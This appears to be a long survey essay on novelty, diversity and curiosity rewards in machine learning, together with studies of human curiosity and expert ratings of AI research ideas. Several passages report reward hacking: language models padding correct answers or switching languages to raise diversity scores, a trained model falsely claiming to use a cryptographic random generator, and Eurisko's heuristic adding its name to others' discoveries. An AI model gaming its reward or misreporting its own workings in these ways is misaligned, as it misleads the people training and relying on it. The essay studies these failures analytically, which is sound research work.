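In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues multiplied a model's diversity score by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one experiment, they measured diversity by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in none of the model's other responses. The model often raised this share by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. After one correct solution, it added a list of the tough parts, a description of lessons learned, suggestions for related problems and a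 difficulty rating.

Suppose a solution has 200 four-word sequences, 40 of them unique, for a score of 0.2. If the model adds reflections containing 300 new sequences, 340 of the 500 are unique and the score rises to 0.68, although the mathematics hasn't changed.

Accuracy on competition problems fell from 23.4% without the bonus to 22.5% with it. A drop that small could easily be mistaken for chance, but Li and colleagues identified the cause by reading the model's output. A classifier trained to recognize whether two solutions use different strategies worked better, raising accuracy to 26.9%. The classifier agreed with held-out labels 89% of the time, but those labels came from another language model, so this figure doesn't show how well it matches human judgment.

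For open-ended requests, Li and colleagues combined their classifier with a reward model that scored the whole response. This too allowed some dubious variety. Asked four times to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original model always chose 53. The newly trained one chose 53 twice, and 73 and 67 once each. In three of the four answers, it said it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator. A language model that is only writing text has no such generator, so these explanations are almost certainly false. Li and colleagues present the answers as an example of greater diversity, but they don't test whether the diversity bonus caused the false claims, which may have come from the reward model's preferences instead.

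### What later defenses assume

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, describe a method called DIVER that has several safeguards on its diversity bonus. It gives the bonus only for correct answers, caps it, and gradually reduces its weight during training. When they also gave the bonus for wrong answers, responses became extremely long and accuracy dropped sharply, because being different is much easier than solving a hard problem. A penalty on length kept responses shorter, but accuracy was still poor. Limiting the bonus to correct answers avoided both problems.

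This is good evidence that a correctness condition helps. But the condition is only sufficient if responses with correct answers contain no padding that the bonus can reward. One version of DIVER measures the share of formulas in a response that don't appear in the model's other attempts. The powers of 5 in the answer about Gretchen's coins would score very well on this measure. The cap limits the reward such padding can earn but doesn't eliminate it.

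Padding apparently wasn't a major problem for DIVER in practice. Another language model ranked its solutions against those of competing methods for completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, and placed DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. Heavy padding should have counted against it on relevance and efficiency.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues also present a theorem that their bonus can't change which behavior is optimal. This follows a standard result about bonuses that cancel out over an episode, but that result requires any remainder to be the same for every outcome. In DIVER, the remainder is the diversity score of the finished response, so two correct answers that originally earned the same reward can now earn different amounts, which makes the practical defenses more important than the theorem.

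*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the correctness condition but adds the novelty bonus at a different step. Like the other math training methods described here, it compares a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the result determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. *ExTra* adds the novelty bonus after this normalization so that the bonus can't distort the reward for being correct.

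Adding the novelty bonus before rather than after normalization can make a large difference. Suppose all six answers in a group are correct, five have a bonus of 0.10 and the sixth has 0.12. If the bonus is added before normalization, the sixth answer scores about 2.24, the same score it would get if it were the only correct answer of the six. Normalization magnifies the trivial 0.02 difference because the answers' rewards are otherwise equal. If the bonus is added afterward, the sixth answer scores 0.12 and the others score 0.10.

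Even with both precautions, the designer has to choose a sensible weight for novelty. At a weight of 1, the model's average accuracy was 52.0%. At a weight of 5, it was 41.6%, below the 48.0% it achieved with no novelty bonus. Hu, Jia and colleagues say that the bonus doesn't encourage arbitrary behavior because only correct answers receive it, but the earlier cases contradict this reasoning, and normalization does nothing about text added after the answer. ExTra also uses the same embedding network that Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments. The improvement in accuracy doesn't rule out padding, because a padded correct answer still counts as correct.

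In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) reward correct answers that are surprising to a frozen reference model, a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. Each answer's score is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising tokens (words or word fragments). The bonus depends on how this score compares with those of other correct answers to the same question, and can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.2.

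If the reference model kept learning, it would gradually assign higher probability to the new solutions, and the target would drift. Freezing the reference prevents this, but it also means that any junk the model finds improbable will stay improbable, as in the noisy-TV problem. A correct answer followed by 100 random tokens would probably earn close to the maximum bonus. The method therefore assumes that, among correct answers, improbable text usually reflects a different way of solving the problem.

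That seems to have been largely true in their experiment, which trained a model only on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. Training without the bonus made the model much less likely to propose a hypothesis or abandon a failing approach. With the bonus, it did both more often, and the share of hard problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 29% to 36%. On the training puzzles, the version that did best at mathematics was more accurate than the ordinarily trained model on two types and less accurate on the other two, scoring 46.0% instead of 79.5% on one of them.

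### Defenses for writing, and a related failure with difficulty

A story has no correct answer to check, so researchers who reward variety in writing need another measure of quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for diversity can produce irrelevant, malformed, wordy or superficially different responses. Its method rewards diversity only when a response meets a quality threshold, and penalizes known ways of exploiting the reward. The threshold depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses a hard constraint to stop the model from earning rewards with very short or malformed text. It then rewards variety in genre, style and tone, because simpler measures based on wording or meaning are easier to exploit.

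These methods protect against failures their designers anticipated. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. Chen and colleagues saw this when they tied the bonus to similarity with the question and the model produced the story about Bobby's dog.

Models can also exploit rewards for difficulty, which, like novelty rewards, are meant to keep giving a learner fresh challenges. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes systems in which one model writes problems and another tries to solve them. The writer's reward usually depends only on how often the solver succeeds. Over time, the writer increasingly produces artificially complicated problems that are hard for the solver but teach it nothing useful, and the solver stops improving. This failure is easier to notice than padding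 because researchers can see progress level off on a fixed set of problems.

### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

One well-documented case can refute the claim that a correctness condition prevents worthless output. In the reported cases, worthless output earned rewards because the novelty bonus covered parts of the response that the quality check did not. Anyone designing a similar reward can look for that gap before training starts.

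The reported cases reveal little about how common the problem is. Chen and colleagues give two examples but no rate, and Li and colleagues say only that their model "often" exploited the bonus. Striking failures are more likely to appear in a paper than uneventful runs, which would make the problem look more common than it is. It could also be underreported, because researchers who track only accuracy may never notice padding, and others may fix a faulty reward early and not mention it. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose the runs in advance and inspect a random sample of outputs from each, much as researchers have had experts check AI-written research ideas for plagiarism.

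### Eurisko

The best-known early case is Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat began in 1976 and that is usually described as having cheated. It used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to invent concepts in areas such as mathematics and circuit design, and it could also invent and modify its own heuristics. Each concept and heuristic had a score called Worth. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the maximum score was 1,000, and Eurisko also recorded who or what had created each concept.

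In the original report, *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) says that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. He and his colleagues couldn't see what made it so good until they monitored it closely and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program's rules could modify its code, including any safeguards, so Lenat eventually set aside a small section of code that the rules couldn't change.

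H59 earned credit for value rather than novelty, so its case relates only indirectly to novelty rewards. It is more like an agent tampering with its own score than a model padding its answers. The language models couldn't change how their answers were scored, so they had to find text that the existing formula would overvalue.

Lenat also reports a welcome exploit. Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game in which a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat called such discoveries loopholes and doubted that they would help a real navy, but his aim was to win the tournament.

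By Lenat's rough estimate, Eurisko spent about half its time in elementary mathematics defining useful objects and operations, about a quarter producing "awful concepts", and the rest trying to create new heuristics and new ways of describing concepts. These figures are his own assessment of a single program, but they are a better guide than the story of H59 to how common worthless output was.

### Images that fooled a classifier

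In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for a classifier that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each category was a cell, and the measure of quality was the classifier's confidence that a picture belonged in that category.

Evolution filled many of the cells with pictures that people couldn't recognize, but the scores didn't reflect this. For example, the classifier labeled a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus. In the runs that produced regular patterns, the classifier's median confidence was about 88%. Unlike the answer checkers in the math experiments, the classifier examined the whole output. But it had learned which features distinguish a school bus from other things in photographs, and evolution could produce those features without producing a recognizable bus.

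Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the photograph classifier with an added category for fooling images, which made it much harder to fool. But when they did the same with a classifier of handwritten digits, evolution kept producing new images that fooled it. The pictures did have some value as art. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of them in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted them and gave them an award.

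## Studies of what people find interesting and judge worthwhile

Output counts as junk only because people don't want it, so any measure of novelty or curiosity has to be checked against people's choices or judgments at some point. Psychologists have recorded what people explore when they are free to choose, and these records help show which formulas resemble human curiosity. AI researchers have asked experts to rate research ideas for novelty and quality, and one team then had other experts carry out some of them to see whether the ratings held up.

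### Interest peaks in the middle

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity from the 1950s to the 1970s, argued that interest rises with novelty and complexity, peaks at intermediate levels, and then falls. Most adults find tic-tac-toe too simple, for example, and few would enjoy chess commentary in a language they don't speak. *Cube Query Interestingness* (Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2023) describes a later account in which interest depends on whether people judge something to be new and complex, and whether they think they can understand it. The second judgment explains why interest falls when things get too strange.

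Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and prediction error don't fit this curve, because they are high for noise, which most people find dull. Compression progress and learning progress fit better, because both are low for things an observer already knows and for things the observer can't learn. But someone who liked medium difficulty without noticing their own progress would produce the same curve.

The peak may also move with the environment. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* argues that curiosity serves to make a person's knowledge as useful as possible, so it should depend on what the person is likely to meet again. Suppose each sighting of a kind of bird halves what is left to learn about it, so that after $n$ sightings the next one teaches $2^{-n}$ units. If every kind is equally likely to turn up tomorrow, a new kind is the most useful to study.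 If a kind's chance of returning is proportional to how often it has appeared, the value of studying it is proportional to $n \times 2^{-n}$, which is 0 for a new kind, 0.5 after one or two sightings and 0.09 after six. The same goal therefore makes new things most interesting in the first environment and partly familiar things most interesting in the second. The paper reports experiments in which people's curiosity changed in this way.

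### Whether people notice their own progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analyzed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game with four families of cartoon monsters. In each round, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters varied in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, they also varied in a feature that didn't affect the food. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the program picked the food at random, so there was nothing to learn.

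Everyone played 15 rounds with each family and then 250 rounds with any families they liked. Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible for a test at the end. The other 186 had no such goal. The table shows how the two groups divided their free rounds.

| Family | Told to learn | No goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature plus an irrelevant one | 19.3% | 21.4% |
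| Combination of two features | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

To explain these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family $i$ a score

$$U_i = w_{PC} \times PC_i + w_{LP} \times LP_i$$

where $PC_i$ is the player's share of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family, and $LP_i$ is the learning progress, the change in that share within those rounds. The weights could differ from player to player. This model beat versions with only one of the two terms for 71% of the players who had a test ahead and 74% of the others. People therefore seem to respond to their own progress even when nobody asks them to learn, a finding that inspired the noise-resistant reward of Hou and colleagues.

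Players who mainly followed their progress mastered all three learnable families 64% of the time, compared with 35% for players who mainly sought out families they got wrong. Ten and colleagues didn't assign these strategies, so the gap may exist because good learners find it easier to notice progress.

The players who were trying hardest to learn spent the most time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. This was partly reasonable, since they didn't know it was random, and they still ended up slightly more accurate than the others. Luck may also have misled them. If someone guesses at random 15 times, their accuracy on the first eight guesses and the last seven will differ by about 20 percentage points on average, which can easily look like progress.

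Similar studies found that novelty matters as well as learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely among several environments. People stayed longer where they were making more progress, and chose where to go next based partly on expected progress and partly on how new the place looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game about characters who hide also preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress.

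### A noisy TV for people

The monster game is a poor test of novelty, because how familiar a family is depends only on the player's earlier choices. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an environment in which novelty, surprise and information gain lead to different behavior. Each of its 61 states was shown as a picture with three disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. A path of six pictures led to a goal, with two traps that sent people back to the start. At the fourth picture, one disk led into a region of 50 pictures. There, two of the three disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path.

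Participants had to reach a goal five times, and knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Each participant kept reaching the same goal, since the chance of ending up at a different one was about one in 100 million. Of the 57 people Modirshanechi and colleagues analyzed, 21 had a goal worth 2 francs, 19 had one worth 3 francs and 17 had one worth 4 francs.

The 2-franc group had good reason to keep looking, because better goals existed. They spent the most time in the random region, and their searches were no shorter in the last round than in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going back there, although they had already found the best prize. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, since when participants drew a map afterward, at least 75% included each link on the path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

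An agent that seeks information gain loses interest in the random region once it has learned that the jumps are random. An agent that seeks novelty prefers whatever it has seen least, and with 50 pictures there is always one it has rarely seen. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models, and the novelty-seeking one fitted people's choices best. By the fifth round it predicted more than 60% of clicks, compared with 33% for chance. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers present it as a summary of the data that may not reflect how people think.

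The study may have underestimated the attraction. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times as many steps as their group's average, and three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If any of them were absorbed in the new pictures, the study left out its most distracted participants. But the only drawback of extra clicks was the time they took, so someone who enjoyed the pictures hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

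These results look inconsistent with those of Ten and colleagues, but the participants had different goals. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reports an earlier experiment of this kind, points out that exploring rarely visited places is a natural way to find a reward whose location is unknown. Someone trying to draw an accurate map would do better to explore the places they are uncertain about. So no single formula for curiosity is likely to fit people in every situation.

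Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random region to a television with endless channels, or a social media feed, rather than to a screen of static. People may get bored with static but keep scrolling through a feed. Other studies have found that curiosity can work against what people want. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* recounts an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv in which people chose between a familiar option that paid off half the time and a new one that, judging by experience, would pay off 20% of the time. They picked the new one in more than 40% of trials, which lowered their expected chance of a reward from 50% to below 38%. In another study, which PsyPost describes, people could click on blurred pictures to reveal unpleasant insects. Uncertainty made them click more and feel worse, but people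 who first had to predict how they would feel clicked less and were happier.

### Caring about the subject

Experimenters often use material that participants have no prior interest in, such as what a cartoon monster eats. This keeps existing interests out of the results, but those interests may largely determine what people want to learn. Looks proposed weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, and he offers this weighting as a description of people too. His clearest examples are faces and relationships. He suggests that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience. If he is right, learning to tell a friend's twins apart is more satisfying than learning to tell two carpet tiles apart, even if both take the same number of bits.

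Gkitsakis and colleagues provide some indirect support for this suggestion, which Looks doesn't test. They studied what makes the result of a database query interesting to the person exploring the data. No single quality dominated, but surprise and relevance to the person's goals seemed to matter more than novelty, which gained some importance later in a session. This suggests that people weight information by what it is about, but the study didn't test whether faces and relationships have a special place.

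### Pictures that people bred

On the website Picbreeder, visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set, giving each quality whatever weight they chose, and the program bred a new set from those by making small random changes. Visitors could publish the results for others to develop further. Kenneth Stanley has described starting with a picture that looked like an alien's face and ending up with a car, whose wheels had developed from the alien's eyes. Someone who had set out to breed a car would have had no reason to start with the alien.

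In 2011 Woolley and Stanley used images that visitors had bred as targets for an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded resemblance to the target. According to Dinh and Wilikofsky (2012), in *NOVELEAT*, the algorithm couldn't recreate the images at the same level of sophistication. Woolley and Stanley concluded that an objective leads a search away from the more interesting results.

The comparison favors the visitors, who could stop at anything they liked, whereas the algorithm had to produce one particular picture that had already turned out well. If visitors started again from scratch, they probably wouldn't arrive at the same car either. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a target picture is a poor guide to the steps that lead to it, but it isn't evidence for rewarding novelty alone, because visitors could choose a picture for any reason, including that it looked a bit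 like a butterfly.

Finding a picture interesting is close to finding it worthwhile, since pictures are mostly for looking at. But the value of a research idea depends on what happens when someone tries it, which a person rating the proposal can't see. Ratings of proposals are therefore good evidence of experts' impressions of ideas, but weaker evidence of their value.

### Research ideas before and after the work

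Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 language-technology researchers to each propose a new way of prompting language models. On each of seven topics, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas and then ranked them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 weren't near-duplicates. A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing who or what had produced them.

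On a scale of 1 to 10, the experts gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They also rated the AI ideas as more exciting, but this difference was statistically significant in only some of the tests. The AI ideas scored 4.85 overall and the human ideas 4.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI system sampled extensively while each person contributed one idea. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, slightly better than their median. The comparison was therefore not between the best ideas of each.

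The experts' overall scores correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.725) but barely with their feasibility scores (0.097). Training a system to raise the overall score would therefore have rewarded sounding new far more than being practical. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports that proposals rated more novel also tended to be rated less feasible, but the correlation in the original study was only −0.073. The ratings were also noisy. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

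In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They randomly assigned 19 participants a human idea and 24 an AI idea, all from topics the participants had chosen. The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

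| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' advantage. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance.

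Part of the reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the actual results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Changes made to the ideas during the projects explain little of the gap. In six projects based on AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned study of human raters with automatic scoring, but the gap remained after Si and colleagues excluded those six. The people given AI ideas did spend less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, though reviewers rated the quality of the code the same in both groups.

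The novelty scores fell even though the researchers weren't allowed to change the proposed methods. The reviewers had more information the second time, but the first novelty scores may also have been higher because reviewers hoped the ideas would work. Novelty and excitement had a correlation of 0.719 in the 2024 ratings, so the experts may not have fully separated the two.

These results concern a model from 2024 and short projects about prompting. They are good evidence that experts can overrate a proposal that sounds new, but they don't show that ideas from current models would lose as much.

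### Old ideas in new words

Experts can also be wrong about novelty itself. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system, four proposals they had published as examples, and ten papers by another program, The AI Scientist.

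The experts judged 18 of the 50 proposals (36%) to be copies of one or two earlier papers or to borrow heavily from a few. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases (24% of the 50). Two of these were among the four published examples. One proposed a "resonance graph", which was another name for the weighted adjacency matrix in a 2023 paper, and the rest of its method matched that paper step by step. The experts who rated this proposal in the 2024 study had not noticed the match.

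Telling people to presume plagiarism may make them see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the similarity score by two points or more. The 24% figure already includes these corrections. A larger gap in the design is that the experts didn't search for the sources of any human proposals, so the study can't show that the AI system copied more than people do. It shows only that a substantial share of the system's apparently new ideas had already appeared in earlier work.

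A disguised copy may still be a good idea, because the original may have worked well. But carrying it out again as if it were new could waste a hundred hours of someone's time, and a novelty score that responds to unfamiliar wording would rate the copy too highly.

Automated novelty checks have improved at catching copies, but they often reject original work. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested several on 380 disguised copies of published papers. ResearchAgent's check caught 338, but it also rejected 260 of the 380 when the source paper was no longer available for comparison. It rejected 98.5% of a separate set of ideas that researchers later published. The check in the second version of The AI Scientist caught 362 copies and rejected 39.2% of the later-published ideas. An agent rewarded for passing such a check could be penalized for ideas that are actually new.

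### Which ideas scientists would take up

A larger study asked scientists which AI ideas they would be willing to adopt. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the puzzles in recent papers from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They sent the hypotheses to the papers' authors, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

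The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true, which had a weight of 0.31 in the statistical model. Feasibility had a weight of 0.13 and novelty 0.12. In the 2024 study, by contrast, novelty was associated with high overall scores. The two studies asked different questions, and a reviewer can admire a risky proposal without being willing to spend a year on it. The statistical methods also differed, because Bao and colleagues estimated the effect of each quality while holding the others constant.

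The scientists were also more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. A system trained to maximize adoption might therefore learn to repeat scientists' own ideas, while one trained to maximize novelty would be pushed away from them. Neither score measures whether a hypothesis is true or important, because the scientists rated the ideas without testing them.

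A dull finding can also be worth knowing. Learning that a popular drug has no effect could spare many patients a useless treatment. Bao and colleagues found that people rarely propose hypotheses of no effect, and that all 26 models did so even less often.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to find ideas that are both unusual and sensible. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas and scored every combination of three. The coherence score, $C$, says how plausibly the three would appear together in a paper. The unavailability score, $U$, says how far the combination is from anything that existing groups of researchers are positioned to propose. After putting both on a common scale, they ranked the combinations by

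$$F_\beta = (1 - \beta)\, z_C + \beta\, z_U$$

where $z_C$ and $z_U$ are the rescaled scores. At $\beta = 1$, only unavailability counts, and the top combinations are often implausible. Artiles and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$. In blind ratings, people scored the resulting ideas about as highly on average as those from the best competing method, and the collection was more varied than those chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ideas also did well in blind comparisons of reports from an automated system that had carried them out. But the competing ideas came from AI models too, so these comparisons can't show whether newer models have closed the gap that Si and colleagues found between AI and human ideas.

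Artiles and colleagues also tested their scores without relying on anyone's opinion of a proposal. They rebuilt the scores from papers published before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in papers the following year. The top-ranked combinations, less than 1% of the total, appeared at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. Researchers had evidently thought the combinations that appeared were worth pursuing, although a published paper can still be useless.

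## Using language models as judges of what is interesting

Human judges are too slow to guide a search that produces thousands of candidates a day. Formulas for novelty are fast, but worthless candidates can easily score well on them. *OMNI* (Zhang et al.) proposes asking a language model instead. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing may have learned the difference even though nobody can express it as a formula.

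### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI decides which task a reinforcement learning agent should practice next:

1. It regularly tests the agent on every task and records how often the agent succeeds.
2. It calculates the learning progress on each task, here the recent change in the success rate. Tasks that the agent has mastered or can't yet do at all score close to zero.
3. It puts the task with the highest success rate on a list of interesting tasks, and asks a language model which of the remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can do the listed ones. It repeats this step until it has sorted every task.
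4. It multiplies the practice weight of each boring task by 0.001.

Once "collect wood" is on the list, for example, the language model should mark "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring. Suppose those nine repeats and one new task, placing a table, all show the same learning progress. The agent would spend 90% of its practice on collecting wood without the language model, and less than 1% with it.

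Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 numerical repeats and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table gives typical results after 100 million steps. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
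|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Learning progress steered the agent away from the impossible tasks but not from the repeats, because the agent's success rate at collecting seven pieces of wood kept changing too. OMNI's agent hardly practiced the repeats, yet it learned roughly 68 of them, compared with 46 for learning progress alone. Presumably an agent that is good at finding wood can collect seven pieces without training specifically for that task. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks such as opening a door and then picking up a key, the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

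The language model had help from its prompts. The Crafter prompt included worked examples that labeled repeats of a mastered task as boring, and the researchers had themselves chosen repeats as the boring tasks. The BabyAI prompt explained that recombinations of mastered skills aren't interesting. These experiments therefore show that a model can apply a distinction people have given it, which is useful but less impressive than finding the distinction itself.

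A third experiment, in a simulated kitchen, gave no such examples. The agent learned 13 tasks invented by GPT-4, compared with 2 under learning progress and none under random choice. But the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread, and most of these were too hard. GPT-4's advantage may have come more from proposing feasible tasks than from a sense of what is interesting.

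### Letting the model build the world

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads about some of the agent's earlier successes and failures, proposes a new task, and writes the code for both the simulated world and the reward. Given a second prompt, the model compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, then went on to cross a bridge with both. The robot learned 16 tasks in that run and failed at 6, and the model rejected one more as uninteresting.

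Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no record of earlier tasks and another that did not include a request for interesting ones. The full system did significantly better on two measures. The first embeds the text and code of each task, reduces the embeddings to a two-dimensional map, and counts the cells that contain a task. The second counts the tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting compared with those already solved.

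The second result is partly circular, because a language model both screened the tasks for interest and graded them. Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting. People agreed with the automatic check of completion 72.7% of the time.

An optimizer could maximize its score on the map by writing tasks whose text and code differed as much as possible, whether or not anyone wanted a robot that could do them. The second measure is harder to satisfy with worthless tasks, since the robot has to solve each one. But a system that maximized it would benefit from finding the easiest acceptable task and repeatedly describing it in new ways. For example, it could describe pushing a box to a marked spot as a rescue, a delivery or a move in a giant chess game.

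### Scoring simulations by how they look

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, apply a similar idea to artificial worlds. They use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which gives similar embeddings to pictures that people would describe in similar words. If $z_T$ is the embedding of a simulation's picture at time $T$, their score for open-endedness is

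$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\max_{T' < T} \langle z_T, z_{T'} \rangle\right]$$

The score is the average similarity between each picture and the most similar earlier one, so lower scores are better. A simulation that returns exactly to an earlier state gets the highest, and therefore worst, possible similarity at that moment. Hughes and colleagues define what is interesting relative to an observer, and here CLIP stands in for a human observer.

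Kumar and colleagues calculated this score for all 262,144 cellular automata in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and its number of living neighbors. The highest scorers produced patterns that neither settled down nor exploded. Conway's Game of Life, the best-known of these automata, ranked in the top 5%. Its gliders and other lifelike patterns have fascinated people for decades, so this is encouraging, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 automata, and nobody asked people to rate the others.

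They also used CLIP to search for simulations that match a caption, and for collections of simulations that look different from one another. Each of the three scores has an undesirable maximum if the simulation can display anything at all:

| Goal of the search | What the score rewards | What could score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Match a caption | pictures that CLIP associates with the caption | a picture that fits the caption according to CLIP but not to people |
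| Open-endedness | pictures unlike any earlier picture | a slideshow of unrelated images |
| Variety | simulations unlike their nearest neighbor | a different still image for each simulation |

A simple cellular automaton can't store a slideshow, so the choice of simulation excludes much of the junk, as the outer walls of the maze did for novelty search. Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata, whose rules are neural networks, out of their search for open-endedness because they suspected that these were too flexible to yield meaningful structure. They also say that a system free to set every pixel of a video would be useless for studying how complex behavior emerges.

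Comparing CLIP embeddings is still clearly better than comparing raw pixels. Two screens of static differ in almost every pixel, but CLIP probably gives them similar embeddings, so static would no longer count as endlessly new. When Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with a pixel comparison in the search for variety, they judged the results by eye to be less varied.

### How well models agree with people about mathematics

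Mathematics offers a better test, because mathematicians leave records of the results they consider important. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) looked at three ways people single out theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Contributors list some as the main results of a file, curators include some in lists such as "100 theorems", and some have names.

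Gangloff asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. For comparison, a simple statistical model made predictions from about 15 measurable features, including the length of the proof and the length of the chain of earlier results it rests on. The table shows how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one from the same field. Guessing would give 50%.

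| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| All features and the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

When the language model could also read the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey. The model was slightly better at picking out the results that authors stated in their introductions for papers that appeared after its release than for earlier ones, so it wasn't just remembering famous papers.

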